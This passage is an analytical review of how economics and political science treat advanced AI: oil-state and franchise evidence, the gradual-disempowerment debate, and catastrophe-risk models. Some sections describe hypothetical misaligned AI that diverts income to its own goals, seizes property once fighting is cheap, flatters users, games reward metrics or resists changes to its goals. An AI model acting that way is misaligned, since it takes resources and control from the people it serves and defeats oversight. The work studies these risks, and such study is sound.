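In *The Oil Curse*, Ross finds that oil-rich countries have less democracy and more civil wars than countries without oil. According to Brookings' *Book Review*, Ross found that until 1980 oil-rich developing countries were about as likely as other developing countries to have authoritarian governments, but that they are now 50% more likely to.

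The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo think such comparisons mislead. Suppose one country has been an autocracy since 1800 and struck oil in 1930, while its neighbor has long been a democracy and has no oil. Comparing the two links oil with autocracy, even though oil did not cause the autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2007), Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past and found that dependence on resources did not undermine democracy or prolong authoritarian rule. In the version published in 2011, they argue that unmeasured differences between countries are the most serious source of error in earlier work.

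These findings conflict less than they seem to. As Andersen and Ross note, Haber and Menaldo's data run from 1800 to 2006, so nearly nine-tenths of the period is before 1980. If oil began to harm democracy only around 1980, an average over two centuries could easily hide the effect. Ross argues that the change came then because oil prices soared in the 1970s and governments across the developing world took over their oil industries.

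If Ross is right, the harm comes when the government controls the income. The United States would resemble an oil country before nationalization, because AI profits go to private companies and reach the state only through taxes. Public ownership of compute, which some economists favor as a way to share AI's income, would make the country more like the oil states Ross worries about.

The institutions a country has when the money arrives also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway is the usual example, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it against the fear that democracy suffers when workers own little capital. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil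 fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that few states are so well run, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

This evidence is somewhat reassuring, because the countries most likely to lead in AI are mostly rich democracies, apart from China. But about 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs. No oil state has been a democracy that could do without nearly everyone's work, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen to one.

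### Why people got the vote

Older theories of democracy offer another test, because they differ on what gave ordinary people power. According to one tradition that emphasizes taxation, rulers have to bargain with the people who pay taxes unless they can get their revenue from a resource such as oil.

Another argument is about war. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Duvenaud similarly explains modern democracy by arguing that countries that gave ordinary people schooling and a say in government became richer and stronger in war than their rivals. Cheap autonomous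 weapons could reverse the effect of iron, since whoever owned the factories that made them would not need an army of citizens.

The best-developed economic theory is about revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) summarizes it from the work of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Suppose an elite receives 100 a year, and a successful revolt would bring the poor 20 a year from then on, but a revolt can succeed in only one year out of ten. In that year the elite will promise the poor any amount, but everyone knows it will stop paying once the danger has passed. Even if it handed over the whole 100 that year, the poor would receive an average of only 10 a year, less than the 20 they would get by revolting. Giving them the vote prevents a revolt, because they can then set taxes even in years when a revolt could not succeed.

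Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found evidence for this theory in Europe between 1820 and 1938, where governments tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high. Bismarck conceded less in the 1880s, when he introduced social insurance while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

According to Eibl and Hertog, fear of revolt also explains why most Gulf monarchies, including Oman, built welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone once AI is advanced. They argue that governments could detect nearly every serious plot, drones could defeat an uprising, and a ruler who had bought off the public could return to repression later.

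On the revolt theory, AI that made rebellion hopeless would remove a reason to grant new rights. It is less clear that people would lose the rights they already have, because the vote gives them power even when nobody is rebelling. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, relies on this when it says that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Political power also does not depend only on economic usefulness. Few pensioners work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote, while slaves and serfs did essential work for centuries without having political rights.

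Pensioners' votes count even though they no longer work, because the people who run elections, courts and armies would mostly refuse to ignore an election result. If AI did those jobs, votes would count only as long as the AI obeyed the law.

### Would the powerful lose power too?

Davidson accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he disputes that everyone would lose power. He thinks the convincing versions of this scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI were aligned, it would tell them truthfully that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe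 caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. He meant AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. A government's AI could be loyal to the institution, and then the officials nominally in charge would end up approving whatever it proposed. It could instead be loyal to one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

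Kulveit's example of power that exists only on paper is the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can no longer spend the money as kings could centuries ago. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that kings lost this power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, rebels drove out James II, and later kings gave way because they knew the same might happen to them. On that reading, the example is closer to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual one.

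Davidson also tried to construct the best case for the opposite view. In his scenario, about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users, and truthful AI sells badly because it makes customers and companies look foolish. People who want to keep up with their rivals have to use AI that puts more than 99% of its effort into its own ends. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still considered it unlikely, because companies could use truthful AI internally. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks leaders might not need to be deceived, since some would accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards.

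*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes much further. Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. The oil-state and franchise research doesn't support a claim that strong, because some people remained in power in every case it covers.

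Ordinary citizens would lose their influence on either account, but the remedies differ. Better alignment research might save everyone from misaligned AI while making it easier for a few people to rule with AI that obeys them. Davidson suggests leaving gradual problems until they emerge, when people will understand them better and have AI to help. That is sensible advice for people who expect to keep their power, but citizens would have to act while their work and votes still gave them influence.

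### Resistance

The economic argument mostly leaves out how people would respond as they lost influence. This is the main objection raised by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and omits the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse the process, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organizing and fighting back.

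English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. People whose living depends on AI might oppose that resistance. The outcome would also vary between countries. Europe's welfare states and China's Communist Party could each restrain AI in ways that the United States might not, which makes it less plausible that citizens everywhere would lose power in the same way.

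Jedlička calls the most extreme possibility a "social singularity", in which people expecting superhuman AI react so strongly that they redirect its development before it arrives. In that case, a warning like *Gradual Disempowerment* could help prevent the outcome it predicts.

The objection is convincing about the transition, when employers and governments still need people, but weaker about the period afterwards. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts, but the same strike would achieve nothing against a studio whose AI wrote better ones. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect even though Britain still needed their labor. Jedlička grants that resistance may fail, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The paper does not specify when each mechanism would be strong enough to matter, so it widens the range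 of possible futures without showing which are likely.

### Early signs

The chain from lost jobs to lost power has several steps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

| Step | Kind of claim | Sign that it is happening | Sign that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income moves from workers to owners of AI and other capital | Economic result, if AI can replace most labor | Labor share falls fastest where firms automate most | Labor share holds steady despite wide use of capable AI |
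| The state comes to depend on AI for revenue | Economic consequence, but tax policy can change it | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages | Consumption taxes or taxes on many kinds of firms replace them |
| The state stops serving citizens | Political conjecture with mixed evidence from oil states | AI-dependent governments cut schools and health care more than similar governments do | Public services improve as AI revenue grows |
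| Citizens cannot reverse this | Political conjecture | Popular laws on AI fail repeatedly, or nobody enforces them | Voters win lasting limits on AI, or a share of its income |
| Leaders and owners lose control too | Political conjecture, with no close precedent | Leaders try to overrule AI systems and fail | They change or switch off systems they dislike |

Drago and Laine propose the revenue test themselves. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They say the curse will be taking hold when government budgets look more like those of Saudi Arabia (75% of revenue from oil), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining) or Norway (about 30% from oil). But Norway and Congo are governed very differently despite having nearly the same figure. The test can show that a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but it cannot predict how the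 government will treat them.

Further decline in American democracy would not by itself show that AI was responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu regards Donald Trump's presidency as a symptom of problems that had been developing in American democracy for years. Comparisons between countries would be more informative. If public services and civil liberties deteriorated mostly where AI had become the main source of tax revenue, even in well-governed democracies, that would support the oil analogy, which Norway's example now weakens.

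## Does treating AI as capital hide the risk of misalignment?

In nearly all the economic models described so far, every machine has an owner. The income from the machines goes to some household, company or government, and the machines have no goals of their own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that economists have "largely focused on AI as a tool to be incorporated into production".

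Critics think that treating AI as capital assumes an answer to the most important question. A model that represents AI as a kind of machinery rules out AI systems pursuing goals that their owners reject. When such a model shows people growing rich after full automation, the result shouldn't reassure anyone, because the model assumes, without testing it, that AI systems would leave people the money.

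### Assumptions from a human economy

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in a February 2026 essay that treating AI as capital hides the risk of misalignment. He describes economic modeling as reducing a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to keep. Economists learned to make that choice by studying economies that people run, and Kulveit doubts that several of their habits would still work after AGI.

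Economists tend to treat consumption as something only people do. In standard theory, a company's profit matters because its owners eventually spend it on themselves. If AI systems owned capital and had goals, they would spend money too. Kulveit thinks economists should probably count that spending as consumption, even though it might not benefit any human.

Economists also tend to take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares a person among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old, whose parents can change what the child wants by coercion or just by pointing out consequences. If AI could do this to adults, getting what they wanted would be weak evidence that they were well off. He suggests that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, as it already protects children.

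Property rights are another example. Owning something often means that a state or a company keeps a record of it, which the state is able and willing to enforce. Despotic and colonial governments have ignored such records when it suited them. An economist who assumes that property will be secure after AGI is therefore also assuming something about who will hold power.

Market models also assume that one can count the participants, but a thousand copies of one AI model bidding in an auction might be a thousand competitors or a single bidder. AI also blurs the line between capital and labor. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but decides very little. AI could be as easy to manufacture as a tractor and still learn new tasks as a farmer does. Kulveit points out that slavery already blurred this line, since slaves did the work of labor while their owners traded them as capital.

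Kulveit accepts narrow models whose authors state the models' limits. He objects when summaries and social media posts turn a narrow result into a forecast. Suppose an analysis ignores ten considerations that could each reverse its conclusion, and the usual assumption about each one has a 60% chance of being right. He calculates that the analysis then holds in only 0.6% of cases.

The arithmetic is correct, since $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.006, but multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent, and those on Kulveit's list are not. Whether AI systems spend money on their own ends, acquire property or manipulate people depends heavily on whether they have goals of their own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have none, and that each assumption is 95% likely to hold if they have none and 25% likely if they do. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance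 that all ten hold is now about 30%.

Dependence between assumptions can also make it less likely that they all hold, and two assumptions that contradict each other can't both be true. Kulveit notes that some economists treat AI as capital that anyone can replicate, but also argue that comparative advantage will protect human jobs, which requires AI to be scarce.

One reader asked for an economic model whose conclusions fail, and suggested that predictions of explosive growth and a falling labor share would still hold if AI systems became consumers. In reply, Kulveit pointed to critiques he had asked an AI model to write of Acemoglu's 2024 estimate and of Trammell and Patel's essay. His personal judgment was that the central assumptions have around a one in a thousand chance of holding for Acemoglu's estimate and one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel's essay. He named Korinek as the main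 example of an economist who avoids such mistakes.

### Four complaints about economics courses

In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that studying economics makes people "dumber" about future AI, though he later said "worse" would have been a better word. He uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running a company.

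Byrnes's first complaint is about the words "labor" and "capital". People who have seen films about robots naturally ask what an intelligent machine would want and who would be stronger in a fight. He thinks economics courses teach them to stop asking these questions by teaching them to classify AGI as capital, like an injection-molding machine.

Next he objects to the expectation that markets settle down. He had set out the reasoning behind that expectation in January 2025, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. When a population grows, wages may dip, but people find new productive things to do and the demand for labor catches up. When demand for a manufactured product such as socks jumps, the price rises until companies build more factories, then falls back to about its old level or lower.

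AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. The pattern for workers implies that its price will stay high, while the pattern for manufactured products implies that its price will become low. Manufacturers build more AGI when the price is high, and AI entrepreneurs find more uses for it when the price is low, so supply and demand both keep growing. Byrnes expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year as a result. Most economists would find that absurd, but he argues that they can't reject it and keep both patterns.

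Byrnes goes too far when he says this market has no equilibrium. As a commenter on the August post pointed out, a market can clear every day while supply and demand both keep growing, and economists routinely study such paths. In the fully automated economy $Y = AK$, each machine earns the same return however many there are. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the process. Byrnes's claim about explosive growth is better supported, but growth economists had already derived that result. His argument also has little to do with misalignment, since it assumes that AGI does not take over.

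Byrnes also warns against using GDP to measure how much AI is changing the world. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, daily life could change radically while measured growth stayed modest. Economists know about this problem. Philip Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP is "not a quantity", partly because economies with different goods are hard to compare.

The last complaint is that courses concentrate on trade and neglect theft and killing. Students learn that trading is better for both sides than isolation. But suppose that trading with people is worth 10 to an AI system and seizing their property is worth 100. The AI does better by trading as long as it would lose more than 90 to fighting and retaliation if it seized the property. If better weapons cut that loss to 20, it would do better by seizing the property.

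### What obedient AI can show

Economists leave things out of a model to see what one mechanism does. Korinek and Suh wanted to know whether automation could make wages collapse. If they had also included misaligned AI, nobody could have told which part of the damage came from automation. Their result shows that workers could lose most of their income even if developers solve alignment.

This defense works better for models that predict harms than for models that predict benefits. If people lose their wages when AI is obedient, misalignment is unlikely to help them. But a model in which people live comfortably on dividends assumes that the AI keeps paying those dividends, and a model in which a tax solves the problem assumes that a government can collect it. Both conclusions depend on the AI being obedient.

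### A leak in the growth model

It is possible to check how much the assumption matters by adding misalignment to a standard model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do this with one extra term in the equation for the growth of capital:

$$\dot{K} = Y - C - X - \delta K$$

Here $\dot{K}$ is the yearly change in the stock of machines, $Y$ is output, $C$ is human consumption and $\delta K$ is the part of the stock that wears out each year. The new term, $X$, is what AI systems use for purposes no human intended. Without $X$, people consume everything they do not invest. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an AI's own consumption replaces $C$.

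Suppose an economy has no workers, and people own its machines, which are worth 200. Each year the machines produce 100 and 5% of them wear out. If the AI that runs them is obedient, the owners invest 20 and consume 80, and the economy grows by 5% a year. If the AI instead diverts 20% of the income to its own goals, the owners receive 80, invest 16 and consume 64. The outcome then depends on how the AI spends its 20.

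| What the AI does with 20% of income | Growth in the first year | Output after 30 years | Human consumption after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is obedient | 5% | 432 | 346 |
| Uses it up | 3% | 243 | 155 |
| Buys machines that pay the owners 80% of what they earn | 13% | 3,912 | 2,503 |
| Buys machines that work only for the AI | 13% | 1.65 million | 155 |

If the AI uses up the income it takes, misalignment works like a tax that pays for nothing, and after 30 years people consume less than half of what they otherwise would have. If it instead buys more machines and keeps diverting only a fifth of the income, people eventually become much richer, because the AI saves more than they would have.

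In the last row, each machine the AI buys earns money to buy more, so growth approaches 45% a year. The owners' own stock of machines still grows by 3% a year, so people aren't poor, but their consumption falls from 64% of the economy to about 0.01%. If the supply of energy were fixed and went to buyers in proportion to their spending, people would lose almost all of their energy.

The last two economies have identical accounts in the first year. Both produce 100, invest 36 and provide 64 for human consumption. They differ in who controls the new machines, which national accounts don't record if people are the legal owners in both.

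Measured output can also depend on bookkeeping. If statisticians treated the 20 that the AI uses up as a running cost, like the energy in Korinek's island example, measured output in the first year would be 80 instead of 100. Byrnes gives a historical comparison in a discussion of his post. The food an owner gave to slaves was an input to production, like fuel for a tractor. If the same people became servants and ate the same food, that food would count as consumption and GDP would rise, although nothing real had changed.

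A reader asked Kulveit which conclusions would fail, and these numbers provide an answer. Growth can still be explosive if AI is misaligned, and the labor share is zero in every row. The conclusions about how well people live fail. With the extra term, the model can represent all of this, but it cannot predict how large the leak will be or whether it will grow.

### Capital, disbelief or careers

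Economists could have left out misalignment because they think of AI as capital, because they don't expect AGI, or because their profession rewards safer topics.

The evidence on whether calling AI "capital" hides the risk of misalignment is mostly testimony. An economics professor who replied to Byrnes said that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. The professor would rather divide inputs into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information and includes both human thought and AI.

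The crucial assumption is that AI is obedient. Calling AI capital makes that assumption easier to overlook, but it does not force anyone to make it. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI is an ordinary input that can produce either consumer goods or copies of itself. Machines that copy themselves too readily take over, and human consumption falls to zero. Conversely, Cunningham and Barnett count AI as labor and still leave out misalignment.

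Economists can also use the theory of incomplete contracts to study AI disobedience. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing such a contract, because developers can't specify in advance everything they want. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds on this idea by modeling AI agents that can divert computing capacity from the firms that own it. Courses may be changing as well. In *LAIbor Economics*, slides for a graduate class at MIT, Autor (2026) asks whether it is enough to think of AI as automating tasks.

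There is better evidence that many economists did not believe in AGI. *What Will Remain for People to Do* says that many of them dismissed it as fanciful until recently, and quotes a group of eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. Some still reject the idea. *Russell's Teapot*, an essay on the website of the economics institute INET, argues that scaling up generative AI cannot produce intelligence. *Do We Need to Redirect AI*, Acemoglu's 2026 slides for the World Bank, says AGI would be the natural path only if machine intelligence were just like human intelligence. An economist who holds either view has little reason to model AGI's goals.

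A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that timing explains most of the disagreement, since academics in every field doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so. The commenter also noted that a growing group of economists does take transformative AI seriously. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake, which weakens his case against economics courses in particular. But he did not accept that timing explains the disagreement, because people worry about what climate change will do by 2100. He replied that someone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as a central fact about the future.

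Economists can doubt that AGI is coming and still worry about misalignment. Acemoglu told *Fortune* that very large productivity gains would need something close to AGI, which he does not expect from the present path. Yet *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) quotes him as saying that current models are obviously doing things "misaligned with human objectives". He worries about systems that satisfy a metric in ways nobody authorized, and wants to confine AI to safe domains. Gans replies that a human always chooses what an AI is trained to pursue, and that people can learn to manage its faults as they manage one another's. But choosing an objective does not guarantee that the AI will pursue what the person meant, which is the problem Hadfield and Koh describe.

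There is less evidence about careers. An economist who works on transformative AI wrote in reply to Kulveit that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, editors prefer to play it safe, and publishing on the subject is "a nightmare", while small changes to established models are much easier to publish. This is one person's first-hand account, and nobody appears to have compared how often journals reject papers with and without misaligned AI. Leading journals do publish work on the broader subject of AI danger. Jones (2026) discusses catastrophic risks in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, though a famous economist's overview probably faces less resistance than a newcomer's unusual model.

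In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*, the filmmaker and investor Charles Ferguson (2026) accuses mainstream economists of seeing smooth, self-adjusting markets everywhere and dismissing both AI's radical benefits and its grave dangers. He blames the profession's habits and its sources of income. His evidence comes mainly from finance, where prominent economists supported deregulation before the 2008 crisis and many earned more from companies than from their universities.

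That record is a reason to distrust a consensus among economists, but it does not show that money made them ignore misalignment. AI companies talk about the danger more than most economists do, and Ferguson praises Anthropic's chief executive for being honest about it. Ferguson also has a financial interest in the subject. He is a partner in six AI venture funds and owns shares in Nvidia and many AI startups, which would be worth more if he is right that AI will change everything fast.

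## What do economic models say once catastrophe is included?

Several economic models include an AI catastrophe, and most of them predate the complaint that economists overlook misalignment. Some take the probability of disaster as given and calculate how much risk to accept, how much to spend on safety or how fast to adopt AI. Others use the economics of contracts and delegation to study why an AI system might act against its owners' wishes.

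### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes people richer every year they run it but might kill everyone, and asks when they should switch it off. In the simple version, consumption grows by $g$ = 10% a year and the yearly chance of extinction, $\delta$, is 1%. A person who consumes $c$ has well-being of

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

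or $\bar u+\log c$ if $\gamma$ is 1. Death counts as zero, and the constant $\bar u$ makes life better than death. The parameter $\gamma$ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is above 1, well-being can never exceed $\bar u$, however rich people become.

It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

$$\delta\,v(c)<g$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, these are about $250,000 and $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. Another year of AI therefore costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, and brings a 10% gain. That is a good bargain, but it gets worse as people grow richer and their lives become more valuable to them. They should stop when $v$ reaches 10.

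With log utility, $v$ rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.72-fold. Raising $v$ from 6 to 10 therefore takes a 55-fold increase in consumption ($2.72^4$), or 40 years of 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, so people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, though higher risk aversion changes this answer drastically.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | Years to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
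|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases, because keeping it on would require $v$ to be below 5, and it is already 6. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With $\gamma$ at 2, an average American should refuse any yearly extinction risk above 1.7%, but someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. They cannot each choose their own level, because everyone shares the same risk.

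### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model avoids guessing the risk. AI brings a single chance of extinction at the start, and the model gives the highest chance worth accepting. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, and measure well-being so that a year of life today is worth 6 and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. The value of the future is then

$$W=\frac{7}{0.01+m}-\frac{1}{0.01+m+g}$$

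where $m$ is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the rate at which people discount the future, after allowing for births. Without AI, growth is 2% and the death rate 1%, so $W$ is $7/0.02-1/0.04$, or 325. With 10% growth it is $7/0.02-1/0.12$, or 341.7. AI is worth the gamble if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which means a risk of up to 4.9%. The same formula gives the other rows.

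| What AI brings | Value of the future | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, no extra growth | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Half the death rate and 10% growth | 458.0 | 29.0% |

In Jones's model, infinite wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because well-being is already at 6 out of a possible 7. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, and Jones notes that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", so a person can trade one risk of dying directly against the other.

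The 29% figure applies when the alternative is never to build the AI. If people could instead remove the danger completely by waiting ten years, the same model gives a different threshold. Waiting lowers the value of the future from 458 to about 431, so it is better to wait whenever the risk of going ahead now exceeds about 6%. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if safety research can lower the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model, and in corrected code from August 2025, a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

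Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and people hardly discount the future, the acceptable risk falls toward zero. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, and a lower death rate means more people alive at any time. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than that, the acceptable risk is lower.

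### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that had a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones claims only that people have made large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

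In the baseline case, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
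| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The share is highest when spending is moderately effective. If it works badly, the money is wasted, and if it works very well, less is needed. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average share is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best share is zero, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

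The recommended shares look far too high, even by the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count one year of the cost instead of ten. Counting all ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the best share would be 15.8% for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk and zero for the baseline risk of 1%.

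The case for heavy spending therefore depends on a higher probability from another source. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With those figures, optimal spending in the corrected model is still very large, but anyone who distrusts the survey has no reason to accept that result.

A simpler version of the method is more dependable. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs $850 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by at least 1 in 12,000. Applying this test requires an estimate of how much safety spending reduces that risk, which Jones assumes instead of measuring. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) nevertheless presents Jones's paper as showing that spending should be over a thousand times higher.

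Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *Longtermism's Limited Role* to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments about the distant future because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot follow them.

### When to adopt slowly

Jones treats AI as a single decision, but an economy can adopt it in some industries before others. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. For example, schools that had come to depend on chatbots might be unable to give them up even if the chatbots harmed learning.

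Waiting is valuable because people learn from the absence of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster will happen at some point. If it is coming, the expected wait is 20 years, so every quiet year makes it less likely that it is coming at all. In their example, half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times what it produces. Their formula gives these results when the old technology improves by 2% a year:

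| Years without disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have adopted, if it improves by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology starts slightly ahead but then falls far behind. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the potential damage grows as quickly as the technology does. Faster growth also reduces the loss from a short delay, because more of the technology's value lies far in the future.

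The effect of faster growth reverses when the damage is smaller than what a sector produces with the new technology. Society would then want to keep using the technology in the long run even after a disaster, and faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually. Faster adoption can also be right if regulation prevents misuse. The model assumes that people learn about the dangers equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology. If they could learn only by using it, it might be best to experiment in a few sectors first.

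In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of any damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

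The 20% probability is an input to the model, set at twice the median in an earlier survey of AI experts to allow for disasters short of extinction. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate of 4%, so it cannot describe explosive growth. Its account of learning suits misuse better than misalignment. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, decades of safely using weaker systems would teach people little about stronger ones, so waiting would be less informative than the table implies.

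In a separate model of regulation under uncertainty, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That is plausible for ordinary harms, but it would not work for extinction because there would be nobody left to sue.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

None of these models explains why AI might cause a disaster. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function, the formula used to score an AI system's behavior in training, to an incomplete contract. Hadfield and Koh made the same comparison seven years later. Developers fail to foresee every situation, and they may find some goals too hard to turn into a reward or too costly to specify, so misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

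Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and ordinary manners fill the gaps in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that a robust solution to alignment will need AI that can consult these outside norms in a similar way. They do not think developers can simply program the norms in, because the norms vary too much with the situation. For example, breaking the vase is acceptable if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients.

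Contract theory also has a more immediate implication for AI developers, who may need to reward measurable goals less strongly than they could. Paying teachers by test scores can make them neglect creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car worse at cooperating with other drivers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about AI that might resist changes to its goals. One idea is to observe how willingly a system asks for human advice, since a misaligned system loses more when humans overrule it. But a misaligned system could choose to ask only about decisions where it has little to lose.

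The paper explains why some misalignment is normal, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks competent engineers will specify the right goal. But it gives no probability of catastrophe, and most incomplete contracts between people do not end in disaster, so incompleteness alone cannot show that the harm will be catastrophic.

### Whose goals?

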